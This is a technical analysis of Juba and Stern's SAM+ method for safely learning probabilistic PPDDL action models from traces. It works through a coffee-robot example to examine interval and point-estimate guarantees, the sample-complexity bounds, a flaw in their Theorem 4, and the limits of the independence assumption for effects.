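Lobel and Parr prove that no better bound exists by constructing two models that differ by exactly this amount. In the first, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward at every step. In the second, it has a small chance at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. Spurious effects in SAM+ create the same situation. In the real domain, the robot under its umbrella never gets wet, but in the least favourable learned model it has a small chance of getting wet at every step, with no way to recover.

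If the policy can recover, the same errors cost much less. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, states the simulation lemma as an exact equation instead of a bound:

Q^π − Q̂^π = γ (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V^π.

The left side is the error in the predicted value of policy π. On the right, P − P̂ is the error in the transition probabilities, and V^π is the real value of each next state. The term in between adds up the one-step errors over the run that the learned model predicts, and γ discounts later steps. If all possible next states have the same value under the policy, the errors in their probabilities cancel out.

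The stuck door shows that the actual loss can be far smaller than the bound. Suppose a push really works half the time, the interval for that probability runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the robot may push up to 20 times. The robot needs two pushes on average, so the L|F|w bound on the loss is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, counting only the door. In the worst case, the probability of opening the door is 1 − 0.6^20, which is less than 0.0001 below the real probability. The loss is this small because the robot is about as well off after a failed push as before it, so the exact chance of failure matters little.

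An approximate model can lead to a larger error when a planner uses it to choose a policy than when it only evaluates one. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy may fall short of the best one by twice the error in the lemma, because the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the chosen one. Worst-case planning with a correct interval model rules out the overestimate. The planner may still underestimate a good policy by up to L|F|w, but the policy it picks does at least as well in the real domain as its worst-case estimate.

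### The failure probability does not grow with the plan

The additive argument requires every interval to contain its true value. The safety theorem already guarantees this for all the intervals in the model at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. A plan of 10,000 steps relies on the same 70 intervals as a plan of ten, so the extra steps don't make a wrong interval more likely. Splitting δ again among the steps of a plan would count the same risk many times.

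A ten-step policy that needs an outcome of probability 0.99 at each step and cannot retry has a real success probability of 0.99^10, or about 0.904. If no interval is wider than 0.001, the intervals lower this by at most 0.05, so the worst-case success probability is at least 0.854. With δ at 0.1, the model is right with probability at least 0.9. If the plan grows to 20 steps, the real success probability falls to 0.818 and the intervals can lower it by up to 0.1, but the model is still right with probability at least 0.9.

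The failure probability adds up when the designers learn new models. Suppose that each month they discard the old traces, collect new ones and run SAM+ again with δ = 0.05. Each model has at most a 5 percent chance of being faulty, but the chance that at least one of the year's twelve models is faulty can be as high as 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 percent. On any given day, the chance that the robot is using a faulty model is still at most 5 percent, so an office that can tolerate an occasional bad month needs no correction. If the robot could injure somebody in its first week with a faulty model, the relevant figure is 46 percent.

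To keep the risk for the whole year at 5 percent, the designers can divide δ by 12. In the coffee domain, this makes the intervals about 15 percent wider for random effects and 34 percent wider for effects that always or never occurred. If they keep the old traces and add new ones, they can instead use confidence sequences for the random effects. A single δ then covers every update, even if they relearn the model after each new trace.

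## Replacing intervals by single probabilities

Most probabilistic planners read ordinary PPDDL, which cannot express intervals. In the grammar that Younes and colleagues published for the 2004 competition, the probability of an effect is a single number between 0 and 1. Juba and Stern therefore also show how to turn SAM+'s output into a point-estimate model, which is written in ordinary PPDDL with one probability for each effect. Its guarantees are weaker than those of the interval model, and one of the two theorems about it is false as stated.

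### One number for each effect

The estimates use the same counts as the intervals: of N uses of the action without the literal, k produced it. The estimated probability depends on the record:

- **The literal sometimes appeared:** k/N.
- **It never appeared:** ln(2|F||A|/δ) / (2N).
- **It always appeared:** 1 − ln(2|F||A|/δ) / (2N).

Each estimate is the midpoint of SAM+'s interval, computed with δ shared among all the intervals in the model and before SAM+ cuts anything off at 0 or 1. In the realistic set of coffee traces, the robot leaves the office with its umbrella 1,000 times. With δ = 0.1, that gives the following action:

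```
(:action leave-with-umbrella
  :precondition (and (in-office) (has-umbrella)
                     (not (is-wet)) (not (has-coffee))
                     (not (user-has-coffee)))
  :effect (and (probabilistic 0.9967 (not (in-office)))
               (probabilistic 0.0033 (is-wet))
               (probabilistic 0.0033 (not (has-umbrella)))
               (probabilistic 0.0033 (has-coffee))
               (probabilistic 0.0033 (user-has-coffee))))
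```

Each "probabilistic" clause is a separate random draw, as the independence assumption requires. If the preconditions don't determine a fluent's value, the model needs a conditional effect for each possible value, such as one for gaining the umbrella and one for losing it. Otherwise a single outcome could make the fluent both true and false.

Some of the probabilities that Juba and Stern print for the coffee robot do not match their own formula. For effects that never occurred, the formula gives:

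| Action | Recorded uses | Printed | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave without umbrella, equal copies | 300 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Leave without umbrella, realistic mix | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0033 |
| Return without umbrella, realistic mix | 105 | 0.3 | 0.031 |

The 0.3 is probably a misplaced decimal point for 0.03. One of the effects in that row is that the robot loses its coffee, so a planner using the printed value would predict this on three walks out of ten instead of three out of a hundred.

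### Added preconditions

A single probability, unlike an interval, does not show how little data it is based on, so Juba and Stern prevent the planner from using estimates based on too few trials. If the data include too few uses of an action in states where a literal is false, the learner adds that literal to the action's preconditions. The planner can then take the action only when the literal is already true, so it never needs the probability that the action makes the literal true.

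How many uses are enough depends on L′, the length of the longest plan that the designers want to allow. For a literal that sometimes appeared, the learner adds it to the preconditions if

N < 8|F|²L′² / ((1 − ε)⁴ε²) · ln(4|F||A|/δ),

and for a literal that always or never appeared, if

N < 2|F|L′ / (ε(1 − ε)²) · ln(2|F||A|/δ).

Both conditions come from requiring that no interval the planner relies on be wider than

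w = ε(1 − ε)² / (2|F|L′).

SAM+'s original preconditions are the literals with N = 0, so this rule can only add preconditions. Every action the point-estimate model allows is therefore still certain to be applicable in the real domain.

The table below gives the thresholds for the coffee domain with ε and δ both set to 0.1. The last column gives the highest probability that an effect that never occurred in the traces can have in the model.

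| Longest plan L′ | Uses needed, effect always or never seen | Uses needed, random effect | Highest probability of an unseen effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 809 | 221,000 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 4,044 | 5.5 million | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 8,088 | 22 million | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 80,900 | 2.2 billion | 0.00004 |

In the realistic set, for example, the robot buys coffee 1,000 times with an umbrella and 105 times without one. For L′ = 1, the 105 purchases are too few to estimate the chance that buying coffee produces an umbrella. The learner therefore adds "has umbrella" to the preconditions, so a robot without an umbrella can no longer buy coffee.

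The rule can also make an action unusable. The robot was dry at the start of all 1,000 recorded exits without an umbrella, so "dry" is a precondition of leaving without one. These exits also count as trials for "wet", but getting wet is a random effect, and the rule requires 221,000 trials even for one-step plans, so the learner adds "wet" as a precondition too. No state is both wet and dry, so the robot can never take the action. Juba and Stern's worked example leaves out the added preconditions, which is why its PPDDL model still contains this action.

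More varied data can make this worse. Suppose an action never changes whether the robot is wet, and the robot takes it 1,000 times, always dry. For L′ = 1, that is enough for the action to stay usable. If the robot instead takes it 800 times dry and 800 times wet, both counts fall just short of the required 809. The learner then adds both "wet" and "dry" as preconditions, so the planner can never use the action, even though the robot has taken it 600 more times.

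The umbrella plan has five steps, so L′ must be at least 5. At L′ = 5, each action in the plan needs 4,044 recorded uses, but none has more than 1,105, so the point-estimate model disables all of them. Because of the factor (1 − ε)², raising ε lowers the threshold only to a minimum of about 2,200, at ε = 1/3. Yet the interval model learned from the same 2,000 traces gives the umbrella plan a worst-case success probability of 0.95. The thresholds are stricter because they must hold for every five-step plan, including plans that a single unexpected outcome would ruin.

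### Effects that exist only in the model

Four of the five effects in the listing above are spurious, meaning that the real action never has them. The robot does not get wet under its umbrella, and walking out of the door does not give the user coffee. The formula gives every unseen effect a positive probability, so more traces make spurious effects less likely in the model but never remove them.

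A worst-case planner never relies on spurious effects, but in a point-estimate model they help as often as the stated number says. Suppose the robot can ring a bell as often as it likes, and the traces contain 300 rings, none of which gave the user coffee. Without the added preconditions, the model gives each ring a probability of 0.011 of doing so. A plan to ring the bell 100 times would then appear to succeed with probability

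1 − (1 − 0.011)^100 ≈ 0.67.

Its real chance of success is zero.

The added preconditions prevent this for plans of up to L′ steps. With L′ = 100, the planner may use the bell only after about 80,900 recorded rings, when the spurious probability is at most 0.00004 per ring. A plan of 100 rings then appears to work with probability at most 0.004. This limit is the same for a plan of L′ rings at any L′, because the permitted spurious probability per ring is inversely proportional to L′.

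This limit does not apply to longer plans. With the same model, 100,000 rings would appear to succeed 98 percent of the time. The designers therefore have to limit plan length during planning as well as learning. PPDDL's default objective does not limit the number of steps. In the 2004 competition, a server sent each planner the number of turns it had. Designers without such a server can add a step counter to the learned model, with one fluent for each step up to L′.

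### The error in Theorem 4

Juba and Stern's safety result (Theorem 4) is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any plan of at most L′ steps has a success probability in the point-estimate model that is at most 1 + ε times its real one.

The action in the listing is a counterexample. Take L′ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The threshold for an effect that never occurred is 809, and the traces contain 1,000 exits with the umbrella, so the learner adds nothing to the preconditions. The robot starts in the office with its umbrella, dry and without coffee, and the goal is that the user has coffee. The plan to leave succeeds with probability 0.0033 in the model and probability zero in the real domain, so the model's probability is more than 1.1 times the real one.

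Unlucky traces cannot cause this failure. Leaving never gives the user coffee, so every set of traces with 1,000 such exits produces the same estimate. The theorem's δ allows for misleading traces, but the bound fails here even though the traces are perfectly accurate.

True probabilities just above zero cause the same problem. An effect with probability 0.0001 has a 90 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 trials. The model would then give it a probability of 0.0033, which is 33 times the true value, but the theorem allows a factor of only 1.1.

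Like the completeness proof for the interval model, this proof mistakenly treats a bound on the difference between two probabilities as a bound on their ratio. An estimate that exceeds a probability q by w/2 is too high by a factor of 1 + w/(2q), which grows without bound as q approaches zero.

A bound on the difference does hold, because the errors add up over fluents and steps as they do for the interval model. When every interval is correct, each estimate is off by at most w/2, so the predicted success probability p̂ of a plan and the real one, p, satisfy

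|p̂ − p| ≤ L′ · |F| · w/2 = ε(1 − ε)²/4 < ε/4.

With ε = 0.1, the largest possible difference is about 0.02, while the difference in the counterexample is only 0.0033. Someone who uses the model should subtract 0.02 from every predicted success probability. The correction hardly matters for a plan with a predicted probability of 0.9, but a plan with a predicted probability of 0.015 may have no chance of succeeding.

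### Success within 3ε of the recorded policies

Theorem 5 is the completeness result for the point-estimate model. Suppose the policies that generated the traces reach their goals with probability p and take L steps on average. The step limit L′ is set to L/ε. For each new problem, the planner picks the policy of at most L′ steps that is most likely to succeed according to the model. With probability at least 1 − 2δ over the traces, the planner's policies reach their goals with probability at least p − 3ε.

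L/ε appears because the theorem assumes only an average run length. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/ε times its average with probability at most ε. For example, if runs take ten steps on average, at most one run in ten can last longer than 100 steps.

Juba and Stern's proof uses Theorem 4 only to conclude that the model overstates success by at most ε. The bound on the difference gives that directly, so the error in Theorem 4 does no damage here. It even leaves some room. With enough traces, the losses are:

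| Source of loss | At most |
|---|---|
| Recorded policies that run for more than L/ε steps | ε |
| Actions and states too rare in the traces for the model to allow | ε/2 |
| The model understates the recorded policy | ε/4 |
| The model overstates the policy that the planner picks | ε/4 |

These losses add up to 2ε, compared with 3ε in the theorem. If the designers know an upper bound on the number of steps any recorded policy takes, they can use that bound as L′, which removes the first loss.

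However, the theorem's proof requires more traces than the theorem states. Juba and Stern take the stated number from the interval model, where the permitted width of an interval depends on L. Here the width depends on L/ε, which is ten times as large when ε is 0.1. The stated number is still enough for effects that always or never occur, but for random effects the proof requires about 1/(2ε²) times as many traces, or 50 times as many at ε = 0.1. With fewer, the model may forbid actions that the recorded policies need, although its predictions for the remaining plans stay within the same margin.

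Using the average length also makes the thresholds high. The realistic coffee traces average 3.1 steps, so at ε = 0.1 the theorem's L′ is 31. An action then needs about 25,000 recorded uses for an effect that always or never occurs, and more than 200 million for a random one. Setting L′ to 5, the length of the longest trace, lowers these thresholds to 4,044 and 5.5 million.

### Planners that ignore the probabilities

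Theorem 5 requires a planner that maximises the probability of success, which many fast planners don't do. Juba and Stern include this condition in the main claim of an earlier abstract of the paper, where they promise a good success rate for "optimal policies under the PPDDL model".

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the winner of the 2004 competition, a planner that removes the probabilities before it plans. It turns the problem into one with fixed effects, finds a plan with a classical planner and follows it until something unexpected happens. Then it plans again from the new state. The winning version keeps only the most likely outcome of each random effect. Applied to a SAM+ model, it would drop every spurious effect, but it would also drop real ones, such as a 40 percent chance of getting soaked.

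A later version of FF-Replan treats each possible outcome as a separate action that the planner can choose at will. Yoon and colleagues found that it beat the official winner of the 2006 competition in all but one of the nine domains. However, a spurious effect in the model could make it fail badly. If the model wrongly listed coffee for the user as a possible outcome of ringing the bell, the planner could choose that outcome and solve the problem in one step. When the robot rang the bell, the state would not change. Because FF-Replan stores the action it has chosen for each state, the robot would keep ringing until its time ran out.

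Spurious effects also make the model much larger for such a planner. The usual translation creates one fixed action for every combination of outcomes. Leaving with the umbrella has five effects that may or may not happen, which makes 32 combinations. An action with 30 such effects would need more than a billion fixed actions. Keller and Eyerich (2011), in *A Polynomial All Outcome Determinization for Probabilistic Planning*, avoid this by applying the effects one after another, with an extra variable to keep them in order. On a route-planning problem with 50 places, where roads may turn out to be blocked, their translation produced 3,550 fixed actions and the usual one produced 29,744. Their method solves the size problem, but the planner can still choose the spurious outcomes.

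To use such a planner, designers could instead give every unseen effect a probability of zero and every effect that always occurred a probability of one. Both values lie inside SAM+'s intervals. The estimates could then be off by w instead of w/2, so the predicted success probability would stay within ε/2 of the real one, and the losses in the table would add up to 2.5ε, still less than 3ε. But a harm that never appeared in the traces would be missing from the model, as it is under maximum likelihood. The added preconditions limit how likely such a harm can be. In the coffee domain, with ε = 0.1 and correct intervals, an unseen soaking would have a probability of at most 0.8 percent over any plan of up to L′ steps.

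## How many traces are needed, and what caution costs

With few traces, SAM+ returns a model that is safe but of little use. Juba and Stern's Theorem 3 gives a number of traces that is always enough to prevent this. The number is very large even for the coffee robot, mostly because the theorem must hold for every possible domain and every way of producing traces.

### An average over problems

Suppose the policies that produced the traces solve a randomly drawn problem with probability p and take L steps on average. Given enough traces, the learned model allows policies whose worst-case success probability, averaged over new problems from the same distribution, is at least p − ε. This holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the random draw of traces. One δ covers the chance that the intervals miss a true probability, and the other covers the chance that the traces contain too little evidence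 about some action. If δ is 0.1, the learned model meets this standard with probability at least 80 percent.

Because p − ε is an average, the whole loss can fall on one kind of problem. Suppose 92 percent of requests are for coffee and 8 percent are for the post, and the recorded policies always succeed at both. With ε at 0.1, a model with a perfect policy for coffee and none for the post satisfies the theorem, because it succeeds on 92 percent of requests and the bound is 90 percent. The theorem does limit how common large losses can be. In its proof, no problem has a negative loss, so if the average loss is 0.1, at most one problem in five can lose 50 percentage points or more.

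The average also depends on the mix of problems. If requests for the post later make up half of all requests, the same model succeeds only half the time. *Action Model Learning Guarantees* (Juba, 2024) states that the guarantees for the whole family of SAM algorithms require future problems to come from the distribution that produced the training traces. If that distribution changes but no problem becomes more than c times as frequent, the average loss is still at most cε. In this example, requests for the post became 6.25 times as frequent, so the limit is 0.625, and the actual loss is 0.5.

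The model stays safe after such a change. Before the robot sets out, the planner finds a worst-case success probability of zero for the post.

### From rare actions to a bound on the loss

The proof divides ε among three sources of loss. It begins with actions that the recorded policies hardly ever use. Juba and Stern call an action ε-useful if it appears in a random trace with probability at least ε. (The printed definition has "at least 1 − ε", but the proof uses ε. In the realistic set of coffee traces, no action appears in more than 56 percent of the traces, so the printed wording would leave the robot with no useful actions at all.)

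In the proof, an action counts as useful if it appears in at least a fraction ε/(4|A|) of traces, where |A| is the number of actions. For the coffee robot, which has seven actions, this threshold is 1 in 280 when ε is 0.1. If each recorded policy were changed to stop whenever it would take an action below the threshold, the change would affect at most 7/280 of runs, so the policy's success rate would fall by at most 2.5 percentage points, or ε/4.

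The next step is to show that every useful action appears in many traces. Among m traces, an action at the threshold should appear in about m/280 of them. The Chernoff bound limits how often a count of independent events falls far below its average, so with high probability every useful action appears in at least m/560 traces.

Even many examples of an action may be too similar for a learner to remove its unnecessary preconditions. Juba and Stern therefore call an action model adequate if, in all but a small share of runs, whenever a recorded policy takes the action in a state, the learned preconditions hold and every interval that matters in that state is narrow. Both conditions depend on how often the traces show the action in a state that lacks a given literal.

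Some combinations of an action and an absent literal will be too rare in the traces. If the robot is already wet at the start of one request in 10,000, the traces may contain too few examples of a wet robot exiting. The proof counts a run as a failure if it needs a combination that occurs in fewer than one trace in 5,600 (ε/(16|A||F|) in general). This adds at most another ε/4 to the bound on the failure probability.

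The remaining runs use only common actions in familiar states, where every interval is at most w wide. Their only loss is the error at each step, which adds up to at most L|F|w. With w a little below ε/(2L|F|), this is at most ε/2, and the three losses total at most ε.

### Sixty-nine trillion traces

The number of traces that Juba and Stern arrive at is

m ≥ 4096|A|²|F|³L² / ((1 − ε)⁴ε⁴) · ln(4|F||A|/δ).

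With five fluents, seven actions, L = 5 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 69 trillion traces. A robot that completed one errand a minute would need about 130 million years to produce that many, and a simulator that generated a million traces a second would need a little over two years.

The steps of the proof explain the formula, which is a product of four factors:

m = 2 · (8|A|/ε) · (32|A||F|/ε) · N, where

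N = 8|F|²L² / ((1 − ε)⁴ε²) · ln(4|F||A|/δ).

N is the number of trials that a random effect needs before its interval is narrow enough, and for the coffee robot it is 5.5 million. The factor 32|A||F|/ε, here 11,200, allows for literals that are rarely absent when the robot takes the action. The factor 8|A|/ε, here 560, allows for actions that are rarely used. The 2 is spare. (An intermediate figure in the printed proof has lower powers of |F| and 1 − ε than its own steps imply, but the final formula is large enough.)

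The factor of 560 is unnecessary because the proof accounts for the rarity of an action twice. The threshold of one in 5,600 is a share of all traces, but the proof applies it only to the traces that contain the action, after already allowing for how few those may be. Counting each combination of an action and an absent literal in the full set of traces removes both the 560 and the 2, which leaves 62 billion. Rare actions then need no separate treatment. Every state lacks half of the literals, so any use of a rare action belongs to a rare combination, which the proof already counts as a loss. In the formula, the power of |A| falls from two to one and the power of 1/ε falls from four to three.

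Most of the remaining excess comes from allowing for difficulties that a particular domain may not have. Suppose every trace comes from a robot that takes its umbrella, so p is 1 and the model must contain a policy with a worst-case success probability of at least 0.9. Each row below adds a fact to the calculation.

| What the calculation uses | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| Theorem 3 as stated | 69 trillion |
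| Rarity counted only once | 62 billion |
| Every effect on the route always or never occurs | 45 million |
| Every trace has the same five actions in the same states | 4,044 |
| The robot can recover from most surprises | About 550 |

A theorem that holds for every distribution can't depend on the last three facts. The designers don't need to know them beforehand, because the planner uses intervals computed from the traces they collected. It can calculate a worst-case success probability from 550 traces or from 50, and that figure is valid whenever the intervals are correct. The designers can therefore use the model without first collecting the theoretical number of traces.

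Without moving the robot, the designers can also estimate the average that the theorem bounds. They draw 200 fresh problems from the same distribution, let the planner find its best worst-case success probability for each, and take the mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, this mean is within 0.1 of the true average with probability at least 96 percent.

### Why fixed effects need so much less

When effects are fixed, Stern and Juba's bound from 2017 is

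m ≥ (2 ln d · |A|/ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)),

where |X| is the number of variables that describe a state and d the largest number of values that any of them can take. Fluents have two values, so a coffee domain without rain would need about 1,200 traces at ε = δ = 0.1. The later bound from Juba and colleagues gives about 790.

The proof works by elimination. A model counts as bad if its preconditions would block more than a fraction ε of the recorded runs. SAM can return a particular bad model only if none of the m traces contradicts it, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. Each action can require a fluent to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, and can affect it in three ways, so 35 action-fluent pairs give 3^70 possible models, a number with 34 digits. But with ε = 0.1, each additional trace lowers the probability bound for a bad model by a tenth, so 790 traces are enough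 to make it unlikely that any bad model remains.

The plan's length doesn't appear in these bounds because a model learned from fixed effects predicts every step exactly. With random effects, longer plans need narrower intervals. This requirement accounts for the L² factor, two of the four powers of 1/ε, and two of the three powers of |F|.

### Polynomial growth and the combination lock

Theorem 3's bound is polynomial, so it grows as fixed powers of the quantities in it. Doubling the number of actions or the average length of a run multiplies it by about four, and doubling the number of fluents multiplies it by a little more than eight. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies it by 13. The bound can be large even for a small domain, but it does not grow exponentially with the domain's size.

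Juba and Stern use a combination lock to show how the number of trials needed can grow exponentially, an example that goes back to Sham Kakade's 2003 doctoral thesis. The lock has one switch for each fluent and opens at only one setting. Every wrong setting produces the same result, so a failed attempt rules out only that setting. Any learner that must handle such domains needs on the order of 2^|F| · |A| trials. Ignoring constant factors, this compares with Theorem 3 as follows, with the coffee domain's seven actions, L = 5 and ε = δ = 0.1.

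| Fluents | Trials for the lock | Traces in Theorem 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 224 | 7 × 10¹³ |
| 54 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100 | 9 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁷ |

With up to 53 fluents, the exponential number is smaller than the polynomial one, so the theorem is not evidence that SAM+ learns quickly in small domains.

The lock poses two difficulties, and traces remove only one of them, which is finding the right setting. Stern and Juba point out that this kind of search can take exponentially many attempts for a learner that starts from nothing, even when actions have fixed effects and simple preconditions. A trace from somebody who knows the combination makes the search unnecessary. If the preconditions of "open" are the positions of 30 switches, a single recorded opening gives SAM all 30, while a learner without a trace might have to try a billion settings.

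The other difficulty is generalising from one setting to another. Suppose instead that anyone can pull the handle at any time, and that the lock opens only if the switches are right. The effect of pulling now depends on all 30 fluents, but SAM+ assumes that effects never depend on fluents in this way. If half of 1,000 recorded pulls were made at the correct setting, SAM+ would pool them all and estimate the chance of opening at about 0.5. The learned model could then give roughly even odds of opening at a setting where the lock never opens. More traces would only narrow the interval around 0.5.

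A learner can allow for such dependence if it is limited. For fixed effects, Juba and colleagues propose tracking every possible condition with at most k literals. With 30 fluents, there are 1,801 such conditions for k = 2 and about five million for k = 5. If an effect may depend on all 30, there are about 200 trillion, too many for the method to be practical.

Generalising also requires the traces to name the actions. Juba identifies missing action names as the main obstacle to using SAM to learn what an unfamiliar agent can do by watching it. Without names, every recorded step might be a different action that works only in that exact state. A model built this way fits the data perfectly but allows only repeats of what the agent has already done, so covering most of the agent's abilities would take a prohibitive number of examples. Juba suggests that assuming a limited number of actions,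 each with a distinct effect, might help, but cautions that the guarantees are only as good as those assumptions.

### When the planner finds no plan

Caution also makes a negative answer hard to interpret. With fixed effects, every plan that SAM's model permits will work, but if the planner finds none, the problem may be unsolvable or the model may be too strict. Stern and Juba calculate how likely the second explanation is. If a share μ of all problems can be solved, and the learned model misses a fraction ε of those, then

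P(solvable | no plan found) = εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ).

Suppose ε is 0.1. If half of all problems are solvable, 9 percent of the negative answers are wrong, but if 90 percent are solvable, 47 percent are wrong. Although the model is equally good in both cases, the second has fewer unsolvable problems, so a larger share of the negative answers are the model's errors.

To bring the 47 percent down to 10 percent, the designers would need an ε of about 0.012. With fixed effects, this reduction in ε raises the bound on the number of traces by a factor of roughly eight. Under Theorem 3, it takes about 3,000 times as many traces.

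With random effects, the planner returns a low worst-case success probability instead of no plan, which again leaves it unclear whether the traces are too few or no good policy exists. An optimistic planner, which assumes the most favourable probabilities in the intervals, can help to distinguish the two. If a policy's success probability is 0 in the worst case and 1 in the best, the traces are too few to judge it, and more data might show that it works. If every policy does poorly even in the best case, narrower intervals won't help. A good policy may still exist, though, because both planners are restricted by all the learned preconditions, including unnecessary ones that may rule it out.

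### The missing experiments

Juba and Stern's 2022 paper proves theorems but reports no experiments. The coffee domain, which they published separately, is an example worked by hand. They chose its four traces and multiplied them by assumed frequencies, so it illustrates the formulas but doesn't test how SAM+ performs on sampled data. As of October 2026, SAM+ appears to have no public implementation and no published test on benchmark domains. *Passive Algorithms*, the documentation for the AMLGym package of action-model learners, lists SAM and three algorithms for incomplete or noisy observations, but all four are for classical domains, where effects are fixed.

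The best available evidence of how many traces are needed in practice therefore comes from Juba and colleagues' experiments with SAM. One trace was enough in every domain except one about parking cars, which took two. FAMA, a learner without safety guarantees, never needed less data than SAM and sometimes needed much more. On the largest version of a domain in which robots paint floor tiles, SAM used 16 action triples and FAMA used 52. In their small logistics example, three traces are enough to learn the real model, while the theoretical bound is 324.

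These results make it plausible that SAM+ also needs far fewer traces than its theorem requires, at least for preconditions, since it learns those in the same way. They provide little evidence about the intervals. The smallest bound for a random effect in the coffee domain still involves millions of trials. That number comes from the accuracy of observed frequencies, which choosing different traces can't improve much.

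The design of the experiments wouldn't carry over either. Juba and colleagues gave SAM one triple at a time and stopped when the learned model was equivalent to the real one. With random effects, the learned model never becomes equivalent, because the intervals always keep some width. A test of SAM+ would have to report, for a given number of traces, the policies' worst-case success probabilities and how far these fall below the policies' success rates in the real domain. It would also have to include domains where effects are not independent, since there the intervals may be wrong however many traces SAM+ receives. The abstract of Deng and Juba's 2026 paper, which removes the independence assumption, mentions no experiments.

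## Effects that occur together

SAM+ learns one probability for each literal. To predict what happens to several literals at once, a planner multiplies these probabilities. Juba and Stern state the independence assumption behind this step as a formula. If p_ℓ is the chance that an action produces literal ℓ, and E is the set of all its possible effects, then exactly the literals in E′ appear with probability

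P(E′) = ∏ p_ℓ (over ℓ in E′) · ∏ (1 − p_ℓ) (over the rest of E).

When effects depend on each other, this product can be badly wrong even if every single p_ℓ is right.

### Correct probabilities, wrong combinations

Suppose an action makes both p and q true with probability 1/2 and otherwise does nothing. A model with independent effects correctly gives each literal a probability of 1/2, but it gives both occurring together a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2.

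| Result, starting with neither | Real probability | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Both p and q | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| p without q | 0 | 1/4 |
| q without p | 0 | 1/4 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If the goal is p without q, a plan that can never work has a one-in-four chance of success under the model. The model's probability of achieving both p and q is half the real one, so approximate completeness fails as well. This second error grows with the number of fluents that change together. For ten fluents that all change together half the time, the probability that all ten change is 1 in 1,024 under the model.

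More data make the first error worse. A worst-case planner rates the plan for "p without q" by multiplying the lower end of the interval for p by the lowest chance that q stays false. If half the recorded uses produced both literals, and SAM+ computes each interval with δ = 0.1, this product is 0.08 after 30 uses, 0.18 after 300 and 0.23 after 3,000, although the real chance is zero. All the intervals contain the true value of 1/2, so the model meets the definition of safety. But every member of the family it describes has independent effects, so the real domain is not in that family and the planner's lower bound does not apply to it.

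Independence can only fail for an action with at least two random effects, because an effect that always or never occurs is independent of everything else. No action in the simplified coffee domain has two, so SAM+'s independence assumption holds there. In the fuller coffee domain, the handover gives the user the coffee with probability 0.8 and leaves the robot without it with probability 0.9. A model that treats these effects as independent predicts that in 8 percent of handovers the user gets the coffee and the robot still has it.

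The traces contain evidence of the problem. Of 300 uses of the first action from a state where neither p nor q holds, about 75 would produce p without q if the effects were independent, but none do. SAM+ discards this evidence because it only counts single literals.

One could keep SAM+'s intervals and drop the independence assumption. Two effects with probabilities of at least x and y occur together with probability at least x + y − 1, however they are related. Dropping the assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly when every effect is nearly certain. For the coffee robot's umbrella plan, the simple bound on success falls from 0.85 to 0.84. But for the action with p and q, the bound is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0, so the planner could not count on ever getting both. To do better, a learner has to find out which effects occur together.

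### Polishing that removes the paint

Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, use a version of Paint/Polish, a familiar test domain in which an agent has to finish an object by painting and polishing it. Polishing has five possible outcomes:

| Outcome of polishing | Probability |
|---|---|
| The object loses its paint | 0.2 |
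| It loses its scratches | 0.2 |
| It becomes polished and loses its paint and scratches | 0.3 |
| It becomes polished and loses its paint | 0.2 |
| Nothing changes | 0.1 |

Both outcomes that polish the object also strip its paint. The object becomes polished with probability 0.5 and keeps its paint with probability 0.3. A model that treats these effects as independent multiplies the two probabilities and predicts that a painted object will end up polished with its paint intact 15 percent of the time, but this never happens.

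The domain also has a "shortcut" action, which both paints and polishes the object with probability 0.05 and otherwise does nothing. Suppose the object is painted but not polished, and there is time for one more action. A planner using the independent model would calculate a 15 percent chance of success for polishing and 5 percent for the shortcut, so it would choose polishing even though only the shortcut could work.

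Actions often have effects that occur together. In a draft on learning planning rules, Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling observe that uncertain effects are rarely all independent, and that an action usually has a few possible outcomes, such as succeeding or failing. Their noisy deictic rules therefore list joint outcomes.

### A short list of effect sets

Deng and Juba study actions of this kind. Each action has a list of effect sets E₁, …, E_k with probabilities that add up to 1. Each use of the action draws one set, makes its literals true and changes nothing else. The number of sets, k, has to be small, but a set can contain any number of literals. The action with p and q has two effect sets, {p, q} and the empty set, and polishing has five.

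An action that either topples thirty dominoes or leaves them all standing has only two possible outcomes. Juba and Stern suggest merging small groups of fluents into one variable, but merging all thirty dominoes would need a variable with over a billion values.

The short list also helps the planner, because an action can lead to at most k next states from any state. A worst-case planner that has a range for each outcome can quickly sort these states from worst to best. With independent random effects, the number of next states can double with each fluent.

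This class does not include everything that SAM+ can handle. Ten independent random effects can combine in 1,024 ways, and each combination would need its own effect set. Deng and Juba's 2023 workshop abstract describes the class as covering "the benchmark domains used in stochastic planning", while the 2026 abstract describes it as covering only "many benchmark domains".

The 2026 abstract claims safety and approximate completeness for this class. It also claims that the algorithm's running time and the number of examples it needs are polynomial if k stays below a fixed constant.

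The abstract does not give the steps of the algorithm, the test that decides where an action is permitted, or the exponents. The exponents matter a great deal in practice. A running time of |F|^k is polynomial for every fixed k, but with 30 fluents it comes to 900 for k = 2 and about 24 million for k = 5. The claims therefore establish what kind of learning is possible, but not how many traces a designer would have to collect.

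### Different outcomes, same next state

Any learner for this class must handle different outcomes that can look alike. Suppose an action has the effect set {p, q} with probability a, {q} with probability b, and no effect with probability c. Whether the learner can tell these outcomes apart in a trace depends on the state before the action.

| Literals true before | Possible observations and their probabilities |
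|---|---|
| Neither | p and q appear (a); only q appears (b); no change (c) |
| p | q appears (a + b); no change (c) |
| q | p appears (a); no change (b + c) |
| Both | No change (1) |

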